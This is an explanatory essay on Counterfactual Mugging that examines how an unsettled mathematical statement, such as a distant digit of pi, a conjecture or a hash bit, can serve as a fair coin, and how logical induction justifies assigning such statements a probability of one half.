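# Logical coins in Counterfactual Mugging: building a fair coin from an unsettled mathematical statement

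## The bet and the job of its coin

Counterfactual Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose under uncertainty. Vladimir Nesov (2009) presented it in *Counterfactual Mugging*, a March post on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning. A predictor, which Nesov names Omega, tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails (the paying result), the predictor asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads (the reward result), the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid the $100 on tails. In Nesov's story, the coin has landed tails, and the predictor explains the arrangement and asks for the money.

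Nesov rules out the easy answers. The predictor is honest, and the agent knows that. The predictor can work out what the agent would do on tails even when the coin lands heads and no request ever comes. Paying changes nothing else in the world, and the two will never meet again, so the agent gains nothing from a reputation for paying. The agent also hears of the game only after the toss, so it had no chance to commit to paying beforehand, say by signing a contract with a third party under which it forfeits $1,000 if it refuses.

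At the moment of the request, paying looks absurd: the agent loses $100 and gets nothing back. Before the toss it would have looked like a bargain. An agent that would refuse keeps its $100 on tails and gets no prize on heads, so its expected gain is zero. An agent that would pay can expect

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950.

Nesov intended the clash, and explained in the comments that he wanted a case where the decision he thought correct looks like losing.

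The $4,950 is the expected value of a policy, a rule that fixes what the agent does in each situation it might meet. Here the policy only has to settle what the agent does when the predictor asks for $100, because on heads the agent has nothing to decide. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best from an earlier state of knowledge (in this case, before the toss) and keeps to it after learning more. The word "updateless" is a little misleading, because the agent does notice what happens around it, and its policy can prescribe different acts in different situations. As one commenter under Nesov's post explained, it acts as its past self would have committed it to act in its current situation. It just doesn't choose the policy again with tails counted as certain.

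Readers disagreed at once over whether an agent ought to behave like this. A contributor who writes as MBlume argued that if you want to be the sort of person who does X when Y happens, you should do X when Y happens. Others answered that one makes a commitment before the coin falls, and that a rational agent should use the information it has gained since then. Another commenter invented a rival being, No-mega, which pays $10,000 to exactly those people who would have refused the original predictor. If q is the chance of meeting No-mega instead, paying is the better policy only when 4,950(1 − q) is greater than 10,000q, which means q must be below about one third. Nesov replied that the commitment covers only the situation he had described, in which the agent knows which being it faces. That seems right as a reading of the problem, but it doesn't answer the objection about new information.

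The coin matters mostly to people who favor paying, because they calculate the expected gain of $4,950 from what is known before the toss, which depends on the coin.

### How even the coin must be

Nesov's coin is fair, but the argument needs much less than that. Let p be the probability of the reward result. The expected gain of the paying policy is then

10,000p − 100(1 − p) = 10,100p − 100,

which is zero at p = 1/101, a little under one per cent. Above that point paying is the better policy. An agent that gave the reward result only one chance in fifty would still expect to gain $102. For a prize R and a request C the threshold is C/(R + C), so the stakes alone decide how far from even the coin may be.

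With a prize of $120, the threshold rises to 100/220, or about 0.455. A fair coin now gives the paying policy an expected gain of only $10, and an agent that assigns the reward result a probability of 0.45 expects to lose $1 by paying. MBlume's *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* (2009) makes the payment and the prize equal. The predictor asks for 1,000 units of utility (a measure of how much the agent values an outcome) on one result and may give 1,000 on the other. The threshold is then one half, so even a slight doubt about the coin's fairness can change whether the agent should pay.

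A reply to MBlume explains why the original stakes are so lopsided. Dollars aren't utility, and someone who would feel the loss of $100 more than the gain of another $100 could sensibly turn down an even bet at equal stakes. With a prize a hundred times the size of the request, that worry hardly matters, and neither do most disputes about whether the coin is *exactly* fair. This helps anyone who wants to replace the coin with something less familiar. A large prize doesn't help if the agent already counts the coin's result as settled, because at p = 0 the formula gives a loss of $100 whatever the prize.

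### A digit of pi in place of the toss

The postscript to Nesov's first post already asks the reader to assume that the coin is deterministic rather than an ordinary chance event. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum event with two possible results yields a branch of the universe for each. Someone who accepts that picture might defend paying $100 as a kind of transfer to another copy of himself, who collects $10,000 in another branch. Nesov wanted to block this defence, so he stipulated that the coin gives the same result in nearly all branches, which leaves almost no copies to collect the prize.

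One commenter objected that this contradicts the claim that the coin is fair. Another answered with the example of whether the 1,098,374,928th digit of pi is odd or even. He didn't know the answer, though he and the predictor could both find out given enough time. If both agreed not to look, the digit would serve them as a fair coin, even though it is the same in every branch. A further reply said that fairness is in the mind of whoever is guessing and is not a property of the coin.

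The guesser in this case has logical uncertainty, which means not knowing what follows from things one already accepts, for lack of time or computing power. Anyone who accepts the definition of pi has accepted everything that fixes its digits, but still can't say what most of them are. Bloom and Demski, in *Logical Uncertainty*, describe this as uncertainty about the implications of one's beliefs, or about the results of computations. They point out that standard probability theory doesn't allow for it. To weigh evidence by Bayes's rule, a reasoner must know how probable each hypothesis makes that evidence, which requires knowing what each hypothesis implies. The theory assumes reasoners know this, but real ones don't always. Bloom and Demski give the example of the googolth digit of pi (a googol is 10 to the power 100). Whether that digit is odd is already settled, but it still seems right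 to assign a probability of one half to its being odd. Yuan (2016) opens *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* by asking for a quick answer about the same digit.

Nesov made the idea a separate problem in September 2009. *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* keeps the payoffs and the honest predictor but replaces "the coin came up tails" with "the 10,000th digit of pi is even". The predictor announces that the digit is 8, an even number, and asks for $100. If the digit had been odd, the predictor would have paid $10,000 to an agent that would have given up $100 on an even digit. A logical coin is a mathematical statement used in this way, with a truth value that is fixed but unknown to the agent. A physical coin is instead a chance event that could have gone the other way without any change in mathematics.

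Nesov thought it plainly false that "the coin could land either way, but a logical truth couldn't be either way". His argument is strong as far as the probability goes. By the time the predictor speaks, a coin that landed tails can't be heads either. If the coin is deterministic, it never could have landed heads, given how it was tossed. The 0.5 in the expected-value calculation came from the agent's ignorance of the result, and before the announcement the agent is just as ignorant of the digit.

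The argument from ignorance doesn't remove one difference between the two coins. A physical coin could have landed heads if it had been flicked slightly differently, but there is no consistent story in which the 10,000th digit of pi is odd. The reward half of the bet depends on what the agent would do on the result that did not occur, so with a logical coin the predictor may have to reason about an impossible case. Nesov proposed that the predictor do this by running the agent's program with the answer about the digit altered. He was less sure about the practical conclusion than about the analogy. Asked in the comments whether one should pay, he said that one should according to the theory, that he had changed his mind more than once about whether this holds for human beings, and that he was trusting the theory in the meantime.

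### What the coin has to supply

The coin in the original bet needs little thought, because a coin toss provides everything the argument uses. If a digit of pi replaces the toss, each of those things has to come from another source.

The agent first needs a probability for the reward result, and it must be above the threshold set by the stakes. The usual 0.5 is based on long experience of tossed coins, but there is no such record for a mathematical statement. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* treats this as a separate difficulty: even someone who knew how to reason about the coin having gone the other way would still not know its true probability. A commenter on Nesov's September post illustrated the problem by asking whether one should still pay if the predictor used the 10,000th positive integer instead of the 10,000th digit of pi, or simply the number 0. Hardly anyone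 has ever been unsure whether 0 is even, so if the digit is a better coin, it must be because of something about the agent's knowledge.

The choice of statement also must not depend on whether the statement is true. Otherwise, a predictor that already knows the digits could pick only even ones and collect $100 every time.

There must also be a definite answer to what the agent would have done on the other result. With a physical coin, we can find the answer by giving the agent the message "the coin landed tails" and seeing whether it pays. The same commenter noted that this works for a digit too, as long as the question is what the agent would do if *told* that the digit was even. But he saw no objective answer to what the agent would do if the digit *were* even, only whatever the predictor's own method happens to produce.

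A comment on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*, a 2012 LessWrong post, describes a case in which the question seems to stop making sense. Suppose the agent always checks the digit before deciding, and the digit is in fact odd. To settle the reward, the predictor has to determine whether the agent would have paid if the digit had been even and the agent had verified this. But a sound check of an odd digit finds it odd. One could imagine the check malfunctioning, but then the agent has to doubt its own reasoning, which is a different problem from the one Nesov set. The commenter concluded that the bet is not well defined for such an agent, but is well defined for one that takes the predictor's word, because the predictor can tell that agent something false. This is hard to reconcile with the honest predictor of the original story, unless the predictor makes the false announcement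 only to a model of the agent.

Finally, a coin toss fixes the moment that separates before from after, and the 0.5 is the probability before the toss. Mathematical knowledge has no such moment, because it arrives gradually and at different times for different people. MBlume had raised a similar worry using a non-mathematical example, in which the coin is a marble in an urn, either red or blue. The agent has spent years gathering evidence about the marble's colour, and their probability has drifted up and down. Unknown to the agent, other people have been running a prediction market, in which traders bet on the answer and the price serves as a shared probability. The predictor now produces a chart of those prices, and it is unclear which of all these probabilities should go into the expected-value calculation. One reply ruled out looking into the urn after the predictor has revealed the colour,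 which is surely correct but leaves nearly all the other choices open.

With a logical coin, whether an agent should pay can depend on when the decision is made. The 2012 post imagines an AI that can't calculate the millionth digit of pi and must write a program to play the game on its behalf, with as much computing power as the program needs. The AI must decide whether the program should pay if the predictor asks. This is equivalent to deciding whether to take a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. Because the AI considers odd and even equally likely, it takes the bet. The program therefore pays, even though by then the digit's parity may be as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. If the program decided afresh using what it can now calculate, it would refuse.

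An agent that pays in this way can still use its own calculations in other problems. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013) came out of a meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI. It distinguishes Counterfactual Mugging from a plain wager on the same digit. In the plain wager, the payout depends only on the digit and the side the agent takes, so the agent should calculate the digit and bet accordingly. In Counterfactual Mugging, the prize depends on what the agent would do if the digit were even, and the paper recommends that the agent pay, using probabilities it inherited from makers who could not do the calculation.

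## Which mathematical statements can serve as a coin

People call a mathematical statement "undecided" for different reasons. Some statements, such as a claim about a distant digit of pi, could be settled by a calculation that nobody has done yet. Others are open conjectures, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted and have no sure method of settling. Still others are independent of the axioms, meaning that the assumptions mathematicians start from neither prove nor refute them. The agent may be equally ignorant in all three cases, but the predictor's position varies much more, because it has to find out how the coin fell before it can know whether to ask for $100.

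### Digits, conjectures and independent sentences

A finite calculation settles whether a digit of pi is odd or even. Anyone can estimate beforehand how long the calculation will take, and the work is the same whether the digit is odd or even. The calculation can also be done as a formal proof. *Distant decimals of π* (2017) describes an algorithm for single digits of pi in base 16 that runs inside Coq, a program for checking mathematical proofs. An agent could therefore, in principle, verify a digit without trusting the predictor's arithmetic.

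Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. A predictor could check the even numbers one by one for a counterexample. If the conjecture is false, the search ends at the first one. If it is true, the search never ends, and the predictor can never conclude from the lack of a counterexample that the coin has landed. A proof would settle the conjecture, but it might come next year or never.

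Goldbach's conjecture also has the wrong odds for a fair coin. Computer searches have found no counterexample up to 4 × 10^18, and larger even numbers tend to have more ways of splitting into two primes, so a larger counterexample would be very surprising. Suppose an agent is 99% sure the conjecture is true, and is asked to pay if it is. The probability of the reward result is then 0.01, and the formula 10,100p − 100 gives the paying policy an expected gain of $1. At 99.9%, the same policy has an expected loss of $89.90. The decision therefore depends on whether the agent is 99% or 99.9% sure, and hardly anyone can tell which of those describes their own confidence.

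Some conjectures have odds closer to even, at least for a while. In the comments under Yuan's post, David Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan on the Poincaré conjecture, a claim about three-dimensional spaces. Experts had no consensus on whether it was true until William Thurston made it part of a broader conjecture. They then came to believe the Poincaré conjecture, although Thurston's work had no direct bearing on it. A coin made from it would have moved away from even odds years before anyone proved it.

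The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of primes, shows how hard it can be to say when a statement was settled. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof he had developed with the company's model Claude. A news report quoted in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?* said the Oxford mathematician James Maynard was "98 or 99 percent certain" that the proof was right. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* noted that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a prize for the problem, still listed it as unsolved that day. By the next day, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*, the communities behind the proof-checking language Lean had confirmed the proof, though the institute waits at least two years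 after publication before it considers an award. Nobody offering this bet in 2009 could have named the year in which the hypothesis would be settled, and even in the week of the announcement the predictor would have had to choose between several dates.

Independence from the axioms is a harder obstacle. Peano arithmetic is the standard list of axioms for the whole numbers. Kurt Gödel showed that these axioms, if consistent, cannot prove the sentence that expresses their consistency. They do not refute it either, because they prove only truths. Yuan explains this uncertainty using models, which are structures in which all the axioms hold. A reasoner with unlimited computing power is certain of everything the axioms prove, so it has no doubts about the digits of pi, but it can still divide its confidence between models where the consistency sentence is true and models where it is false.

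This gives an independent sentence one advantage over a digit, since each answer describes a consistent possibility, as each result of a coin toss does. But however fast the predictor computes, it cannot settle the sentence by proof from those axioms, so it may never learn whether to ask for $100 or pay out $10,000. It could adopt a further axiom that settles the sentence, but then the result depends on which axiom it chooses, and the agent has to accept that axiom too. Nearly everyone who relies on Peano arithmetic accepts that it is consistent, so this sentence is at least as lopsided a coin as Goldbach's conjecture. There is no such agreement about the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets that the usual axioms of set theory leave open, and some philosophers of mathematics doubt that it has a truth value at all.

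An open conjecture may also turn out to be independent, and the predictor would not know this in advance. If Peano arithmetic cannot settle Goldbach's conjecture, then the conjecture is true, because Peano arithmetic can verify any counterexample.

### Prime numbers

Whether a large number is prime is as definite as whether a digit is even, and a computer can check a hundred-digit number almost at once, but the odds are far from even. Yuan gives 1/ln N as a reasonable probability that a large number N is prime, before any divisibility tests. For a number near 10^100, that is about 1/230, or 0.43%. If "prime" is the result that brings the reward, the policy of paying has an expected loss of about $56.

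The probability also changes with very little arithmetic. An agent that notices N is odd should double it, which cuts the expected loss to about $12. If the agent then checks that 3 does not divide N, the probability rises to 1.3% and paying has an expected gain of about $32, which reverses the decision. Nobody knows of a comparably easy check that gives evidence about the parity of a distant digit of pi.

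A much better coin is whether the 10^20th prime leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. Every prime above 2 leaves a remainder of 1 or 3, and number theorists have proved that in the long run each remainder accounts for half of the primes. This result is stronger than anything mathematicians have proved about how evenly the digits of pi are distributed.

### The window of difficulty

A mathematical statement can serve as a coin only if the predictor can compute whether it is true and the agent cannot do so at the time used to set the bet's probabilities. What happens if the agent computes the answer later is a separate question of timing.

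Nesov's coin, the 10,000th digit of pi, is too easy for anyone with a computer to work out. Numberworld's *Pi*, a page of computing records and check digits, confirms that it is 8, the value in his story. The digit is still a good coin for a person who has to answer on the spot without a computer. MathWorld's *Pi Digits* reports that Ludolph van Ceulen, who died in 1610, spent much of his life on the first 35 decimals.

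The coin in the 2012 problem is the millionth digit of pi, which is 1. Because 1 is odd, the AI's program would collect the $10,000. Computers first calculated pi to a million decimal places in 1973, and today anyone can look the digit up. The AI in the problem must therefore lack both the computing power to calculate the digit and access to references that list it.

Whether the 10^15th digit of π qualifies depends on the base. In decimal, the record is 314 trillion digits (3.14 × 10^14), which StorageReview, a technology publication, computed on a single server in 110 days, ending in November 2025. Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) confirms the record. The 10^15th digit is about three times as far out. If the time grew in proportion, the same server would need about a year. It would also need far more storage than the record run's peak of 1.4 pebibytes (about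 1.6 million gigabytes), because this method computes all the earlier digits too. A well-equipped predictor could compute the digit but an agent without a data centre could not, so it falls well inside the window.

In hexadecimal notation, which is base 16 and uses the letters A to F for the values ten to fifteen, the same position is much easier to reach. David Bailey, Peter Borwein and Simon Plouffe found the reason in 1996, in a formula that now carries their initials, BBP:

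π = Σ (1/16^k) × [4/(8k+1) − 2/(8k+4) − 1/(8k+5) − 1/(8k+6)], summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

Multiplying pi by 16^n moves the point n places to the right, so the fractional part of the result begins with the hexadecimal digit after the nth. In the part of the sum that contains 8k+1, the terms become 4 × 16^(n−k)/(8k+1). When k is no larger than n, 16^(n−k) is a whole number, and only its remainder after division by 8k+1 affects the fractional part. Repeated squaring gives that remainder without computing 16^(n−k) in full, which is usually an enormous number. Beyond k = n, the terms shrink so fast that only a few are needed. The other three parts work in the same way. Combining all four, dropping the whole-number part and multiplying by 16 gives a number whose whole-number part is the digit.

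The method needs very little memory, but later digits take longer to compute. Sze (2010), in *The Two Quadrillionth Bit of Pi is 0!*, used a faster relative of the formula on a cluster of computers at Yahoo and showed that the running time is essentially proportional to the position. Bits near position 10^12 took 121 days of processor time, and bits near 10^14 took about 40 years. The bit named in the title, at position 2 × 10^15, took 503 years of processor time, which a thousand machines completed in 23 days. Takahashi (2016) computed the 10^17th hexadecimal digit, an A, which stands for ten and so is even. That took 512 nodes of a supercomputer about 320 hours. At the same rate, the 10^15th hexadecimal digit would take them a little over three hours.

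No formula of this kind provides the same shortcut for decimal digits. *Sagan numbers* (2012) cites a 2004 proof by Jonathan Borwein, David Borwein and William Galway that pi has no formula of the basic BBP type in any base that is not a power of two. Their theorem does not rule out other methods, and Plouffe published one for decimal digits in 2022, but finding the nth digit with it requires factorials with far more than n digits, so it is not a comparable shortcut. MathWorld adds that an approximation very close to pi can still give the wrong digit if it falls across a rounding boundary, so a predictor that uses the method also needs a bound on its error. Sze and Takahashi checked their own calculations by running each one twice from slightly different starting positions and accepting only the digits on which both runs agreed.

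No predictor made of ordinary matter could compute the 10^100th digit. The BBP sum for it would have about 10^100 terms, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. The calculation would take more than 10^81 years on Takahashi's machines. Nobody could ever carry out the bet, though it still makes sense if one stipulates that the predictor knows the digit, as writers on Omega usually do.

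These limits depend on known methods, which change. In 1989, as *History of the formulas and algorithms for pi* (2008) recounts, the Borwein brothers claimed that computing a single binary digit of pi could not be easier than computing all the digits before it. Seven years later one of them helped to show the opposite. *Parallel Integer Relation Detection* reports that a computer search found the formula behind this result, and that an ordinary personal computer of the time could then compute the millionth hexadecimal digit in about a minute. Someone who had picked a distant binary digit in 1989 because it seemed hard to compute would have badly overestimated the difficulty. No theorem rules out another such surprise, even for the 10^100th digit.

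### How even the digits of pi are

Besides falling within the difficulty window, the coin needs odd and even digits to be about equally common. Mathematicians have much evidence that this holds for pi, but no proof. A number is normal in base 10 if every string of k digits appears in its decimal expansion with a long-run frequency of 1/10^k. If pi is normal, half its digits are even, but nobody has proved that pi is normal either.

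Recent progress on pi does not narrow this gap. Cook (2026), in *Irrationality exponent of π*, reports a proof published by OpenAI that the irrationality exponent of pi, a measure of how closely fractions can approximate it, is 2. If the proof is correct, then for large n, a run of zeros that starts after the nth decimal place cannot be much longer than n digits. A number could satisfy that limit and still have far more even digits than odd ones.

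The alternative is to count the digits. University of Exeter's *Pi digits and decimal places* gives the tally for the first million decimals of pi: 99,959 zeros, 100,026 twos, 100,230 fours, 99,548 sixes and 99,985 eights. That makes 499,748 even digits, 252 short of half. For N fair tosses, the standard deviation, the usual measure of how far chance moves the count from half, is √N/2, or 500 for a million tosses. The shortfall is about half of that, and a fair coin would land further from an even split in most runs of a million tosses. MathWorld lists tallies that allow the same comparison at other lengths.

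| Decimals counted | Even digits | Difference from half | Standard deviation for fair tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 4,970 | −30 | 50 |
| 1,000,000 | 499,748 | −252 | 500 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 500,000,922,020 | +922,020 | 500,000 |

The surplus in the last row is about 1.8 standard deviations. Fair tosses would produce a deviation at least that large about once in fifteen tries, so the surplus is not worrying. Even if it reflected a real bias, the bias would be less than one part in a million and would change the value of paying in Nesov's bet by less than a cent. A bias that small could change the decision only if the stakes were equal, as in MBlume's version.

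Equal totals of odd and even digits are not enough, because a sequence that alternated odd and even forever would have them and still be predictable. Pi has also done well on broader tests, and *One-Time Pads from the Digits of Pi* (2021) describes its digits as highly random by statistical standards. But every test examines digits that have already been computed, so trusting the 10^15th decimal means assuming that later digits resemble the earlier ones.

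A proof of normality would not be enough, because the digits of a normal number can be easy to predict. The number 0.123456789101112…, formed by writing the whole numbers in order, is normal in base 10, and a few lines of arithmetic give its 10^100th digit. The coin also requires that the agent have no quick way to guess the digit. How that kind of ignorance justifies a probability of one half is a question for the theory of logical uncertainty.

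### Bits from a hash function

Cryptographers design some functions to be unpredictable in this way. A cryptographic hash function turns any text into a fixed-length string of bits, and a small change to the text scrambles the whole string. SHA-256, a widely used example, produces 256 bits. A logical coin could be the statement that the first bit of the SHA-256 hash of a certain sentence is 1.

People trust the two coins for different reasons. They believe pi's digits are evenly distributed because they have counted them, though pi was never designed to be unpredictable. Trusting the hash bit requires a hardness assumption, that no method using much less computation than the hash itself can guess the bit noticeably better than chance. This goes beyond the best-known requirement for hash functions, that nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the input. Nobody has proved either property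 for SHA-256, but many skilled people have attacked it in public for years without finding such a guessing method. This evidence bears more directly on the bet than digit counts do, because the attackers were looking for exactly the kind of advantage that would make the coin unfair.

There is also no published table in which to look up the hash bit, because nobody can store the hashes of all possible sentences. *One-Time Pads from the Digits of Pi* warns against using a stretch of pi as a secret key, because an ordinary 500-gigabyte disk holds a trillion hexadecimal digits and a computer can search them all. A coin based on a digit of pi doesn't need to be secret in that sense, but anyone with the disk can look up the parity of every digit on it.

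A single hash, however, is far too easy. A computer finishes it in well under a thousandth of a second, so the bit falls inside the window only for an agent without a computer. One remedy is to hash the result repeatedly, say 10^15 times, and use a bit of the final output. Each step needs the result of the one before, so extra machines do not help, and the predictor needs either a faster processor than the agent's or a head start. The BBP sum, by contrast, can be split across machines, and Sze divided his largest calculation into 35,000 separate jobs.

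The predictor could instead keep the hashed sentence secret. The agent would then lack a fact about the predictor as well as the result of a calculation, and the coin would no longer be purely logical. A time-lock puzzle avoids this. The predictor multiplies two large primes and publishes the product. It then asks for the last bit of the number left after starting with 2 and squaring a trillion times, keeping only the remainder on division by the product at each step. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, so the predictor can get the answer quickly without a faster computer. As far as anyone knows, everyone else has to do the squarings one after another. The published product determines the primes, so the agent is still ignorant only of mathematics.

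## When a reasoner should give such a statement a probability of one half

An agent that gives the reward result a probability of one half expects to gain $4,950 from a policy of paying. Standard probability theory allows that probability for a coin toss but not for a digit of pi, because it requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) applies this rule to the claim that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7. If the claim is true, it is a theorem, and every statement, including 1 + 1 = 2, implies a theorem. Anyone who obeys the rule must then be at least as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. If the claim is false, the same argument makes its denial certain, so the claim must have a probability of zero.

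Philosophers call a reasoner logically omniscient if it is certain of everything that follows from what it accepts. Yuan traces the requirement of omniscience to the axioms of probability, under which equivalent statements have the same probability. Once a reasoner accepts the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a triviality such as 0 = 0.

The usual defence of these axioms is the Dutch book argument, which says that anyone whose probabilities break them will accept a set of bets, called a Dutch book, that loses money whatever happens. Suppose an agent pays 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a certain digit is odd, and the digit is in fact even. The ticket loses in every consistent possibility, so this purchase alone is a Dutch book. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, note that the bookmaker only needs to know a logical fact that the other person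 doesn't. This makes the argument an odd test of rationality, because someone who bets on a coin with a person who has peeked at it will also lose, and nobody would call the loser's probabilities incoherent.

### Savage's remote digit and Hacking's reply

The statistician L. J. Savage had built a theory of personal probability, which measures people's beliefs by the bets they would accept. In *Difficulties in the Theory of Personal Probability* (1967), he raised the problem against his own theory. He imagined a person who has to risk money on a remote digit of pi. To comply fully with the theory, the person would have to compute the digit first, even if the computation cost more than the prize. For the 10^15th decimal, that could mean running a large server for a year before placing a $100 bet. Savage asked whether one could improve the theory by allowing for the resources that thinking takes,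 or whether that would lead to paradox.

Hacking replied the same year in *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, replacing logical possibility with what is possible as far as the person knows. On this view, a set of bets is unreasonable only if it loses in every case the person hasn't ruled out. Someone who hasn't computed the digit has ruled out neither odd nor even. The 50-cent ticket loses in one of those cases and wins in the other, so it is no longer a Dutch book. The person must be certain of what they have worked out, but not of everything that follows from it.

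Probabilities can then change through reasoning alone. David Corfield gives an example in the comments under Yuan's post. You have worked out a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and you are 50% sure it is right. A friend points out that if you set the height to zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. You already knew the area of a ring, so you have learned only what your formula implies. Suppose you had thought there was a 10% chance that the formula was wrong and would still pass this test. Your new probability that it is right is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.1), or about 83%.

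Hacking's proposal permits a probability of one half for an uncomputed digit, but it also permits 0.9. Garrabrant and colleagues raise this difficulty about proposals that relax the rule until somebody has proved the implication, since these proposals leave open which probabilities to use before then. *Embedded Agency* (2019) remarks that mathematicians seem to have no special trouble reasoning about unproved statements, and asks what makes such reasoning good, if not immunity to bad bets.

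### The digit as one of many

Most people who say "one half" are comparing the digit with other digits. Their principle is that a reasoner who knows nothing that bears on a claim should go by how often similar claims are true, and Garrabrant and colleagues trace it to Savage's paper. They would be suspicious of anyone who was almost sure, without a reason, that the 10^100th digit is a 9.

The word "similar" needs a definition, and the natural one depends on the agent's knowledge. Start with the digit in the bet and go through the other positions one by one. Keep a position if you know exactly as much about its digit as about the digit in the bet, and drop it otherwise. You would drop any decimals you have memorised and any you have looked up. The position number itself makes no difference as long as you know no special fact about that position. The digits that remain are your reference class,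 and the share of them that are even is your probability. Nobody has counted that share, so you have to estimate it from digits that people have computed, about half of which are even. (Mathematicians haven't proved that the pattern continues.)

An agent can reasonably use one half even though the bet concerns a single digit, which has one definite value and wasn't drawn at random. The objection that the only correct probability is 0 or 1 would apply equally to a tossed coin that nobody has looked at yet. It also gives no usable advice, because an agent that doesn't know the digit can't tell which of the two to use. With one half, the agent can at least set sensible prices. Suppose half of the digits in the class are even, and at every position the agent pays 45 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is even. It then makes an average of 5 cents a ticket.

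An agent can work out the digit by thinking, but not how the coin landed, as Garrabrant and colleagues stress. One half is therefore the right probability only while the agent hasn't computed the digit.

The choice of class causes more trouble than the definite value does. The 10,000th decimal of pi belongs both to the class of uncomputed decimals and to the class of decimals whose positions are powers of ten. The 10th, 100th and 1,000th decimals are 5, 9 and 9. Someone relying on those would have expected another odd digit, but the 10,000th is 8. Three cases are too few to rely on, but a narrower class isn't always a mistake. With the large number N that might be prime, narrowing the class changed the probability enough to reverse the decision about paying. To be confident in one half, an agent needs some assurance that no narrower class it could have picked would give a different answer.

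### A market in mathematical statements

*Logical Induction* turns that assurance into a definition. Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices. On each day n, the reasoner sets a price for a share in each sentence of a formal language. A share is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents means a probability of one half. Meanwhile, a slow deductive process publishes theorems. By day n, it might have published every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The reasoner tries to set good prices before the proofs arrive.

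The paper tests the prices with programs it calls traders. Each day, a trader takes all the prices so far as input and outputs how many shares to buy or sell. It must be efficient, meaning that its running time on day n is at most a constant times some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³. Most of its shares will be in sentences that nobody has settled yet, so the paper values its holdings under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems published so far. A trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed loss but rise without limit as the days pass. A market that no efficient trader exploits is a logical inductor.

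Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem is proved on day t, the trader has risked at most 50t cents. Every share it buys afterwards brings a certain profit of 50 cents, so it exploits the market by making unlimited gains at bounded risk. A trader can also profit from sentences that nobody will ever prove. Suppose it spends $5 on ten shares in each of two sentences, priced at 20 and 30 cents. Once a proof appears that at least one of the two is true, the shares are together worth at least $10, even if the axioms never determine which one is true.

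The logical induction criterion is a weaker version of the ban on Dutch books. A reasoner violates it only if an efficient strategy can make unlimited gains from the reasoner at limited risk. A bookmaker who has computed one digit can therefore take 50 cents from a logical inductor, and the inductor still meets the criterion. A reasoner can also meet it while giving probability one half to a statement about an uncomputed digit, although doing so violates the ban on Dutch books.

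Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every such process of deduction. For any single trader, one can find prices at which it makes no trades. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one large trader and posts the prices at which that trader does nothing. This works only if traders change their orders gradually as prices change. For a sentence that amounts to "my price is below 50 cents", a trader that bought at any price below 50 cents and sold at any other would leave the reasoner with no stable price to post. A trader that shifts gradually from buying to selling does neither at some price in between.

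### Pseudorandom sequences

The result about digits concerns a sequence of sentences S₁, S₂, S₃ and so on. An efficient program must be able to write the sentences down, and the axioms must prove or refute each one. A weighting gives each sentence a number wᵢ between 0 and 1, and these numbers must add up to infinity. If every weight is 0 or 1, the weighting simply picks out an infinite subsequence. Let Tᵢ be 1 if Sᵢ is true and 0 if it is false. The sequence is pseudorandom with frequency p if

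(w₁T₁ + … + wₙTₙ) / (w₁ + … + wₙ) → p as n grows,

for every weighting that an efficient program can compute, even with the help of the market's prices.

The definition requires every infinite class that the agent could efficiently pick out to contain the same share of true sentences, so choosing a narrower such class doesn't change the share. By the theorem, the price of Sₙ on day n then approaches p.

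To see why, suppose p is one half, but the price on day n keeps dropping to 45 cents or less. A trader buys a share whenever that happens. The prices determine those days, so the definition applies to them, and half of the shares eventually pay $1. The trader therefore makes at least 5 cents a share on average. If it also limits how many unsettled shares it holds at once, its risk stays bounded while its profit grows without limit, which is impossible against a logical inductor. If the price kept rising above one half, a trader could sell instead.

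Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate the theorem with digits of pi at positions given by the Ackermann function. The first three positions are 3, 7 and 61, but the fourth is far too large to write out in decimal. The sentence "the digit at the nth of these positions is a 7" is short, but nobody could check it by day n. If no efficient method predicts these digits, a logical inductor's price for the sentence approaches 10 cents, and its price for "the digit is even" approaches 50 cents.

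The positions must be this remote because the time limit grows with n. A trader can compute the ordinary nth digit of pi by day n, since known methods take less than a fixed power of n steps. The price of "the nth digit of pi is even" therefore moves towards $0 or $1 instead of settling near 50 cents. Positions of the form 10^n are remote enough, as far as anyone knows, because known methods need at least about 10^n steps to reach them. The hundredth sentence is then about the googolth digit. The digits of 0.123456789101112… at the same positions are easy to calculate, so prices for sentences about them approach the correct answers.

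This argument does not require treating pi as random. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes this as an advance over earlier models of limited reasoners, which tended to treat the output of an unfinished computation as a random event. In a logical inductor, a probability of one half is the price at which no efficiently computable betting strategy can keep making money forever.

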